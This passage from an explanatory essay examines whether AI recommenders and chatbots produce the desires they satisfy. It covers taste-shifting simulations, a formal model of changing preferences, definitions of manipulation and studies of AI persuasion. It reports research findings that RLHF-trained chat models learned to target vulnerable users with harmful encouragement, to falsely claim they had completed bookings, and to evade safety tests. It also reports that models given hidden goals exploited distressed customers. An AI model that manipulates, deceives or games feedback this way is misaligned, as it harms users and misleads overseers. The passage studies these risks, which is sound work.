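| Trained on long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained on long-term engagement moved most users to one region of the circle. It scored highest when judged by users' current tastes, but their new choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. A company that looked only at engagement would have picked this recommender.

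The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. Because the penalty consists of those two scores, their improvement shows that it works as designed, but not that users were better off. A random feed is also a debatable stand-in for no influence, since it can give people new interests.

Real companies can't see their users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another program to infer tastes from records of past recommendations and choices, and to predict how a new recommender would change them. This program ranked the recommenders in the right order but scored the harmful one too high. When the researchers used the program's simulated users to train a recommender without the penalty, the program estimated that recommender's total score at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. A company that used such a program to check its recommender before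 release could therefore underestimate the damage, especially for the most harmful recommenders.

These simulations don't show how easily real people change. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift happens in their news simulation "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive. The simulations do show that if users can change in ways that raise the score, ordinary training methods can find out how to change them, even when nobody has programmed them to do so. This is useful to know because training might have missed the opportunity.

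### Language models and susceptible users

Chatbots can adapt to each person in ways that a menu of three news sources doesn't allow. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, in conversations that included emotional support, travel booking and personal decisions. After each round of training, the researchers collected ratings of the updated model's conversations and trained it again.

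When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. The researchers then had only 2% of the users in the emotional support setting reward harmful answers. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, whom it could identify from background details, and still gave appropriate answers to the other 98%.

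Such a small minority was enough because the model could treat it differently from everyone else. Suppose susceptible users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice would please 98% of users and giving everyone encouragement would please 2%, but a model that can tell the groups apart can please them all. It can therefore raise its score by treating the minority badly without treating the majority any worse.

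Most of these susceptible users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the model learned to support an existing desire rather than produce a new one. In the setting about personal decisions, users started out undecided, and the model made them much more likely to choose the harmful option, partly by leaving out its drawbacks. That is closer to producing a desire, although omitting facts influences users through their beliefs. The researchers also arranged for users who chose the harmful option to have a good experience afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic.

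The travel setting comes closest to the argument about superintelligence. The booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when told, so the model learned to claim that it had booked the ticket. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. It couldn't supply the ticket, so it got better ratings by making people want the ticket less. A real traveller might respond differently and book through another website.

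General tests of flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test results but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that a model treats everyone well.

Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that their result matters as long as a small fraction of real people give feedback of this kind. That seems a modest assumption, and later work on a deployed chatbot supports part of it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. It also scored flattery highly, because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end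 of a conversation, when people exchange pleasantries. The developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only as one factor in ranking candidate answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward function fitted to people's comparisons of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mathematically analyses a related problem, sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief. It traces how sycophancy grows as training puts more weight on reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more cautiously that current methods, including RLHF, "may reward models for manipulating users".

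Models can also single out vulnerable people without training on user feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's assistant and a hidden instruction to promote the option they would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen promoted it, and 12 used a customer's distress or lack of money as a reason to accept. The nine open models did this 10.4 percentage points more often to customers who said that money was extremely tight than to customers who said the opposite. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so capable models need not behave this way.

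Because Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote to fictional customers, their study can't show whether a real customer would have wanted the voucher instead of the refund. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used real participants in the United States, Britain and India, and separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

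### Learning a preference or producing one

Suppose sailing videos go from one in ten to six in ten of the videos in a woman's feed over a year, and she watches most of them. The recommender may have given her a passion for sailing or found one she already had, and its records could look the same either way.

Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the difficulty with two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. The recommender has identical data on both, but only Alice is likely to click on an article about national politics. If she does, and her feed fills with politics, the recommender has learned something about her. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a feed can suppress such evidence. If it underestimates a user's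 taste for something, it rarely shows that content, so the user gets few chances to correct the estimate.

A recommendation can also change what people choose by informing them. Someone who discovers a good channel will probably click on its next video, but may still want the same kind of entertainment. In a field experiment on a film website, Aridor et al. (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, found that recommendations made people watch more of the recommended films than exposure alone would explain. They also surveyed people's expectations of films they hadn't seen, and the results favoured information as the explanation, so the underlying desire may not have changed, as with the fluoride toothpaste.

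When sceptics asked online for evidence that deployed recommenders change tastes to make people predictable, the replies mainly cited simulations. Carroll and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. An analysis of more than 50,000 Amazon customers, republished by HackerNoon, found that, by one measure, changing one's preferences on the site had become harder over time. But the findings are difficult to generalise because of how the researchers selected customers, and a recommender can keep using an old estimate of someone's taste without changing the taste itself.

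In a laboratory setting, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, found that the rating a recommender displayed affected how much people said they liked television programmes they had just watched. Like the choice-blindness results, this shows that stated preferences can be changed, but not that any company's training has produced a system that exploits the effect.

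To tell whether a recommender learns people's tastes or produces them, researchers would have to look at what people choose outside the feed. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing choices in a fixed context when preferences can't be observed directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to a recommender trained on long-term engagement or to a random feed. Before the experiment and a year later, everyone would choose from the same list of activities, with the same descriptions. The two groups will see very different feeds. If the recommender only learns tastes, they will still make similar choices from the list, but if it produces tastes, their choices will differ too.

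The researchers would need to follow up everyone, including people who stopped using the service, or they might mistake a change in who uses it for a change in users' tastes. They should also give both groups the same information about the activities, so that different choices are less likely to reflect different knowledge. A second follow-up, after some months without either feed, would show whether the new tastes lasted.

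Even a clear difference would show only that some desires resulted from the recommender. To call them manufactured, researchers would need evidence that the system had selected them. Kasirzadeh and Evans provide a test for this. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In a simulation, researchers can switch that effect off, train the recommender again and compare its recommendations.

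Nobody can hold real people's tastes fixed, but a company could train a second recommender on simulated users whose tastes never change. It could then look for cases where only the original recommender shows people things they dislike before giving them what they want. If those people then became easier to predict, tampering with their tastes would be a good explanation. But real tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the feed, and the original recommender may just be better at keeping up with them. The comparison would be most convincing where the original recommender got fewer clicks for weeks because it showed a user content they had given no sign of wanting.

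## 2024: what "aligned to your desires" means when desires can be changed

Even if a company could tell exactly which of its users' desires its recommender had produced, it would still have to decide whether the recommender should serve the desires people had before they used it, those they have at each moment, or those they end up with. The last option rules out much less than it appears to, because a recommender that can change desires could satisfy it by getting people to want what it already gives them.

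### Why a match between outcome and desire proves little

Take the rule "bring about what the person finally wants", and call it the match condition.

1. A system chooses a sequence of inputs and then an outcome. The inputs settle what the person finally wants.
2. The system meets the match condition if it brings about the outcome that the person then wants most.
3. Suppose that, for every outcome, some sequence of inputs would make the person want that outcome most, and that the system could still bring the outcome about afterwards.
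4. Then the system can meet the match condition with any outcome, by supplying the right inputs first.
5. So the match condition excludes no outcome.

The condition still excludes some combinations, such as giving Ines the simulated aviary while she wants to play the cello. But the system can fix that mismatch by changing either the outcome or Ines, and both satisfy the condition equally. The choice then depends on something else in the system's score, which in her case was how few resources the birds required.

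The assumption in the third step is much stronger than the experiments on faces and political attitudes support, and hunger and pain probably make it false. A weaker version of the argument doesn't need that assumption. The match condition permits an outcome if and only if at least one reachable desire ranks it first. Suppose Ines most wants an orchestra, and a system could leave her with an orchestra, an aviary, a chess club or an empty room. If the system could also make her want the aviary or the chess club most, but never the empty room, the condition would permit everything except the empty room. If it couldn't change her desires, the condition would permit only the orchestra.

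Each new desire that a system learns to produce can add to the permitted outcomes but can't remove any. The condition therefore restrains a system less as the system gets better at changing people, when a safeguard should restrain it more. Requiring more intense satisfaction excludes outcomes that people could come to want only mildly, but this helps only a little, because a more capable system might make people want those outcomes more.

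### A model in which the person can change

In 2024 Carroll and colleagues formalized this problem as the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making a sequence of choices. In the standard model, the agent takes an action *a* in state *s*, and the world moves to a new state *s*′ with a certain probability. One fixed reward function scores each step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps.

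A DR-MDP has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *A*, the actions the system can take
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, each written θ
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action *a* when they are in *s* and θ
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ, with a separate function for each θ

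A person in one cognitive state can rate steps that happen while they are in another. For example, a sober man can judge the orders he would give when drunk. Developers could instead keep a single reward function by treating the person's cognitive state as part of the world. But the most natural way to do this lets only the person's self at each step rate that step, which decides in advance whose ratings count.

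A cognitive state includes whatever affects the person's ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues group these together because programs that learn rewards from behaviour can't reliably separate them. Such a program may mistake a weak chess player's bad moves for a desire to lose. Because a cognitive state includes more than desires, it can change while desires stay the same, as when someone who likes breakfast refuses a second one after eating the first.

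A policy is optimal for a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total rating when every step is rated according to θ. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal for every reachable cognitive state. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of how their cognitive state develops, compared with the inaction baseline, in which the system does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

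This definition is deliberately broad. It would cover a system rewarded only for behaving randomly, if random behaviour happened to change people. So an influence incentive doesn't imply that the resulting desire is manufactured.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the simplest example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for a step returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions as follows.

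| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them, while Influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he later stops believing them. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Doing nothing for *H* steps scores 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step, which natural Bob rates, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and influence scores 0. Over three, doing nothing scores 30 and influence scores 100, so influence scores higher at any horizon longer than two steps.

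| Policy over ten steps | Total by natural Bob's ratings | Total by influenced Bob's ratings | Total by Bob's ratings at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Someone might reply that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were so bad for Bob, natural Bob would have rated it far below −100. To prevent the influence over ten steps, he would have to rate the first showing below −800. But if influenced Bob then raised his own rating from 100 to 200, influencing him would again produce the higher total. Carroll and colleagues point out that the two Bobs could keep outbidding each other forever. Adding their ratings together also assumes that a point means the same to natural Bob as to influenced Bob, and it's hard to see how anyone could check that.

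### Eight objectives

People's wants also change without AI. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines whether a system should follow someone's latest moral preferences, earlier ones or a combination of the two. The later judgement may be more carefully considered, or the person may have stopped weighing all the information in front of them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, using Bob and several other cases. One case, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to pursue this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each step of that life at −10.

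In the table, *r*(θ, *t*) is the rating that cognitive state θ gives to step *t*. The person's actual state at step *t* is θ(*t*), so they start in θ(0) and end in θ(*H*). Σ is a sum over all steps, and *p*(θ, *t*) is the probability that the person would be in θ at step *t* if the system did nothing. *V*(θ, π) is the expected total rating that θ would give policy π. The last two columns show the best policy for Bob and for Derek. Bob starts in his natural state with more than two steps ahead of him.

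| Objective | Rule for choosing a policy | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Maximise Σ *r*(θ(*t*), *t*) | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Maximise Σ *r*(θ(*H*), *t*) | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | Maximise Σ *r*(θ(0), *t*) | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Maximise Σ *p*(θ, *t*) × *r*(θ, *t*), summed over every θ as well | Do nothing | Influence |
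| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise Σ *r*(θ(*t*), *t*) among policies that don't influence the person | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Maximise *r*(θ(*t*), *t*) for the current step alone | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | Maximise Σ *r*(θ′, *t*) for one chosen state θ′ | Depends on θ′ | Depends on θ′ |
| ParetoUD | Require *V*(θ, π) ≥ *V*(θ, do nothing) for every θ, then pick a policy that no other such policy beats for one θ without being worse for another | Do nothing | Do nothing |

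Real-time reward is appealing because the person who lives through each moment gets to judge it. Recommenders trained on long-term engagement roughly maximize it, since each click comes from the user as they are at the time. But maximizing real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it can go wrong even when all of a person's possible selves agree. Suppose a woman rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and that after being influenced she rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction both before and after, yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 185.

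Final reward has the person judge everything in retrospect, when people often understand things better. It comes closest to the match condition and fails for the same reason. For Bob, it fails even with a horizon of one step, because afterwards he would rate inaction at 10 and the conspiracy theories at 100. For Derek, the highest-scoring plan keeps him working as a poet until the last step and then lets him stop, so that his old ambition returns before the final judgment and he approves of the years he disliked.

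Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for language models resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. A model can therefore score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This comparison treats each fragment of text as a separate step. If a whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks more like the myopic objective.

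Under initial reward, the system rates everything by the preferences the person had at the start. Changing the person later can't change those ratings, so the system seems to have no reason to do it. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the system will keep him one. If he happened to return to his natural state, it would influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again, against his wishes at the time. Asking him again every year might not help, since the system would have kept him the same and he would give the same answer. Likewise, a therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

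A variant of the cooking game *Overcooked* shows how real-time and initial reward can give a robot opposite incentives. The robot and a human player make soup together, and the player comes to enjoy whichever task they do. At first the player cares only about delivering finished soups. Every soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loved carrying onions could get more enjoyment from each soup than one who loved carrying plates. Under real-time reward, the robot has a reason to block the plates until the player starts carrying onions and learns to like it. Under initial reward, it has a reason to stop the player from ever carrying an onion, even when carrying one would raise the team's score, because the player might enjoy it and start carrying more.

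In Derek's case, serving his initial desires changes them. At the start he values life as a poet, however unhappy it makes him, so the system pushes him into it and keeps him there. He then comes to dislike poetry, though nothing in the objective rewards that change. After a hundred steps, his own ratings of this life total −1,000. If he hated it a hundred times as much, the total would be −100,000, but the system's score would be the same. So a system whose objective ignores a person's new desires can still change the old ones.

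The natural shifts reward uses the ratings people would have come to hold without the system. This leaves room for people to outgrow their initial preferences, so it avoids some of the lock-in. But Derek would keep his ambition without the system, so a system with this objective would still push him into poetry. The objective also doesn't reward the system for helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

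Constrained real-time reward goes further by forbidding the system from changing how the person's cognitive state would have developed without it. Within that limit, the system serves the person as they are at each moment. Under this rule it leaves both Bob and Derek alone, but in most of the examples the rule permits only inaction. An AI tutor would break the rule if it made its pupil fonder of geometry than they would otherwise have been.

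Myopic reward is meant to remove the incentive by having the system optimize only for the current step. Such a system leaves natural Bob alone, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. It is also less useful for anything that requires planning.

Developers can also be wrong about whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the user would keep watching during that session. Suppose engineers train a program to make this prediction, always recommend the video with the highest prediction, and then retrain the program on the results. The new prediction for each video reflects what the recommender shows afterwards. Repeating this cycle improves the recommendations in the same way as a standard long-term planning method. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, the cycle eventually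 reaches the same policy as that method, even though the program only picks one video at a time. Real platforms have imperfect predictions and changing audiences, so they may fall well short of that policy.

Privileged reward evaluates outcomes by the desires of one chosen cognitive state. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example, though it uses an idealised self that nobody could actually become. This objective may work if the developers choose the state well. It doesn't prevent influence, though, since Derek's ambitious self would send him into a life that changes him. Instead of relying on wants, Ruan would ask how much something adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. By that standard, making Ines love birds is worth nothing unless it leaves her better able to live well. The system would then gain nothing merely by creating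 desires it can satisfy, but someone would still have to decide what flourishing includes.

ParetoUD takes its name from Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". It requires every reachable self to rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. The first requirement generalises a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2022 for nudges, small interventions meant to steer people's choices. He suggested that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens.

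ParetoUD allows some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all rate either career above remaining undecided, so the system may encourage Taylor towards either one. The objective doesn't determine which career the system should encourage, although the choice will affect who Taylor becomes.

Under ParetoUD, any reachable self can veto a policy, so a system that is better at changing people gives more selves a veto. Suppose again that a person could come to want any outcome most. Some reachable self would then most want the result of inaction and would veto every policy that led elsewhere. ParetoUD would therefore permit only that result, although the match condition permits every outcome under the same assumption. For a superintelligent system, ParetoUD would probably need some limit on which reachable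 selves have a veto, and setting that limit means deciding whose wishes count.

### How far ahead the system plans

Influencing Bob benefits the system only from the third step onwards, so a developer might try to solve the problem with a short horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens as horizons grow, for a finite model with no chance events in which a person has two possible cognitive states. The person moves from the first state to the second only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and can never move back. Bob's case differs slightly because he recovers when the system does nothing.

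Let *r̄* be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. Suppose some policy achieves a higher *r̄* once the person is in the second state than any policy can achieve by leaving them in the first. By the theorem, real-time reward then creates an influence incentive if the horizon is long enough.

The proof compares a fixed loss with a gain that keeps growing. The system reaches the second state in a limited number of steps and may lose reward along the way. After that, it gains slightly more per step than it otherwise could. If it loses 500 points and then gains an extra half point per step, it makes up the loss after 1,000 further steps. Because the model contains only finitely many situations, some horizon is long enough for influence to beat every alternative. A companion chatbot that exchanged ten messages a day with someone would reach 1,000 steps in just over three months.

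The theorem therefore gives a reason to worry about systems that people use for years, but only if influence raises average ratings. It doesn't show how often that happens.

A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes more steps than it allows, and it can remove the incentive for slow influence, but it doesn't rule out influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes one step ahead accounts only for the click, while one with a longer horizon can also account for the loss of trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough to reward getting the user addicted.

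There may be no safe range of horizons either. In one of the paper's constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps and 9 in the third, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that. Influence is the better policy only at horizons from 6 to 15, so a developer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem. In another example, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one. Carroll and colleagues don't expect real cases to switch back and forth like this, but the examples show that a good result at one horizon doesn't guarantee a good result at another.

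### What counts as doing nothing

The definition of influence and several of the objectives rely on an inaction baseline, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to define in practice. An assistant that gives advice can stay silent, but a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

Inaction would be even harder to define for a system that generates most of what someone sees and hears. Switching off Ines's simulated world after two years would be a drastic intervention, and it wouldn't turn her into the person she would have been without it. How much ParetoUD permits depends on the definition. If inaction means a blank screen, every possible Ines might prefer almost anything to it, so ParetoUD would permit nearly everything. It might permit very little if inaction means her old life with a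 good cello teacher. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

Even a clear baseline may not be worth protecting. Kanwal and Tran cite public health campaigns that try to change preferences shaped by addiction or misinformation. A system required to let a smoker's desires develop naturally would have to leave the craving alone, even if it could easily help the smoker lose it.

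Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every reachable cognitive state and how each action would change the person. In practice, developers would have to estimate both. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing among objectives is difficult even with perfect knowledge. They are right about that. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but they contain no data about actual people, so they don't show how often real systems face cases like Bob's.

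They suggest that the same model could describe a society, with each θ standing for its collective preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* studies the question at that scale, examining how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social ties and differences among people. Models with only one user include none of these factors.

### The same numbers in two stories

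The model cannot directly represent a preference about being influenced. Its reward functions rate actions and their effects on the world, but not the change from one cognitive state to another. Natural Bob's rating of −100 could mean that he finds conspiracy theories tedious or that he dreads becoming someone who believes them, and only the second is an objection to being changed.

The most serious limit comes from a second story with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then rates nudges at 100 and inaction at −100. When energised, Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

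Many people will think the system should leave Bob alone but may nudge Diana. No rule based only on the states, actions, probabilities and ratings can give both answers, because these are identical in the two cases. A more intelligent system could calculate the best policy faster, but it would face the same problem if it had only this information. Someone who thinks Diana should be free to stay on the sofa can treat the two cases alike, but would have to explain why her considered wish to exercise counts for so little.

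The obvious response is to add the details that distinguish the cases, such as whether the influence relied on falsehoods or whether the person had agreed to it. Later proposals for separating acceptable from unacceptable change try to do this. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description of each case is incomplete, but they doubt that developers could elicit and record everything relevant. Even consent, which seems simple, can be hard to use. If Diana hired the trainer on an energetic morning, she agreed when she liked being nudged, and she may want to cancel when she is tired and on the sofa.

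## 2019 to 2026: how engineered experience differs from persuasion and media

The ratings don't distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, so anyone who approves of nudging her but objects to influencing him has to look at how the influence works. People already distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation in everyday language, but none of these words quite fits a simulated world that someone enters knowingly.

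### Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Some weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, while others are personal, such as a teenager's moment of insecurity. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

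Persuasion, in their terms, means offering reasons that a person can evaluate. Coercion means limiting someone's options until only one is rational. Both usually happen in the open. Deception is a form of manipulation, but a manipulator can also influence someone's desires and emotions without saying anything false.

On this account, even a kind manipulator does harm. If a friend secretly steers a man into eating well and exercising, the man becomes healthier but no longer understands why he acts as he does. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so only experiments can show whether a particular technology reduces autonomy.

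The definition of manipulation as hidden influence is still in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls the hidden-influence view the most influential in the field, but warns that covertness is only a proxy for manipulation and sometimes a misleading one.

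### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A system can manipulate people even if its designers never meant it to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four features that a definition for such cases might use:

- Incentive: influencing the person would raise the system's reward during training.
- Intent: the system's behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. This doesn't require the system to have a mind.
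- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person is worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Incentive, intent, covertness and harm are each hard to use as criteria for manipulation. An untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive to do so. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is unreliable, since even designers don't fully understand their systems. Judging harm requires a baseline and a view about which changes are bad, which is also a difficulty for the formal objectives.

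Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids having to judge whether it is harmful. That definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises, which is useful only if it changes what pupils believe. Carroll and colleagues think people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to make them learn more maths. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't assent.

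### Accepting the simulation openly

Suppose that before Ines begins, she reads and agrees to a notice saying that the system will generate most of her experience for two years and may change her tastes. Susser and colleagues would still call what follows manipulation, because to neutralise the influence she would have to understand who was influencing her, with what strategies, and why. She doesn't know that the system chooses films to make her love birds, or that it does so because birds take few resources to provide.

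If the system told her every evening what it had done that day, what effect it predicted and what it stood to gain, its influence would no longer be hidden, so it wouldn't be manipulation under the 2019 definition. It wouldn't be coercion either, because she could go back to the cello whenever she liked. But it would be hard to call it persuasion, since a film that makes her fond of herons may give her no reason to prefer herons to music, so Susser and colleagues' categories don't cover this case.

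Under the 2023 account, the same arrangement would count as persuasion if her assent is meaningful. The system would still have an incentive and an intent to change her, and she might still end up worse off. Her assent also becomes weaker evidence over time, because by day 300 the system has had 299 days to influence her.

Disclosure may not reduce the effect much either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved people's views of policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Telling readers that an AI had written the messages made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of those readers believed it. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people resist a chatbot more when they think it is biased. Perhaps knowing that a source has an agenda protects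 people better than knowing that it is a machine. If so, the evening report on what the system stood to gain would be the most useful part of the disclosure.

### Five cases compared

The table compares typical examples of five kinds of influence.

| Case | Works through reasons the person can assess | Adapts to the individual | Learns from responses | Controls competing evidence | Person can leave |
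| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisement | Sometimes | Only if targeted | Slowly, from sales or clicks | No | Easily |
| Ranked news feed | The posts may, the ranking doesn't | Yes | Yes | Only within the feed | Yes, at some social cost |
| Teacher | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly, during lessons | Often not before a certain age |
| Persuasive chatbot | Mostly, but claims may be false | Yes | Yes, during the conversation | Only during the conversation | Easily |
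| Complete simulated environment | Only if the system chooses to | Yes | Yes, from everything the person does | Almost entirely | Depends on the design |

These distinctions can separate two uses of the same medium. An advert with a doctor's contact details on a health website informs people who are looking for a doctor. Susser and colleagues would object to a psychiatrist's advert shown only to people with suspected depression, at the times of day when they felt worst.

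What a system learns from responses also depends on which responses it records. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* that engagement is at best an indirect proxy for the values users say they hold.

No experiment has put people in a complete simulated environment for years. Chatbots and feeds each have some of its features, and researchers have tested both on thousands of people.

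### What one conversation can do

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Conversations with AI have had larger effects in trials. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

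The average version of the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model.

Of the eight strategies tested, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. Adapting to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points. But the models had only a participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, a few personal details, which is far less than a system could learn from years of someone's behaviour.

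About 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The most persuasive combinations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, four times the average. About 30% of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which models argued for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish elections. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,300 participants, support for the model's candidate rose by about two to three points out of 100. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump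 voters 3.9 points towards her. A similar experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts produced shifts of ten points or more, which fits the earlier evidence that strong preferences are harder to move. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, though the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

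People also found it hard to assess the reasons they heard. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including elite debaters, some of them world champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). So an argument can succeed because people don't or can't check its reasons, even when they could assess them in principle.

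Most of the effect of a conversation fades. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but only about a fifth of the change remained a week later.

| Study | What changed | Time until follow-up | Share of effect remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
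| *Synthetic Contact with AI* | Warmth towards the other party | One week | About 21% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinions on policy | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Support for a candidate | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Opinions on policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

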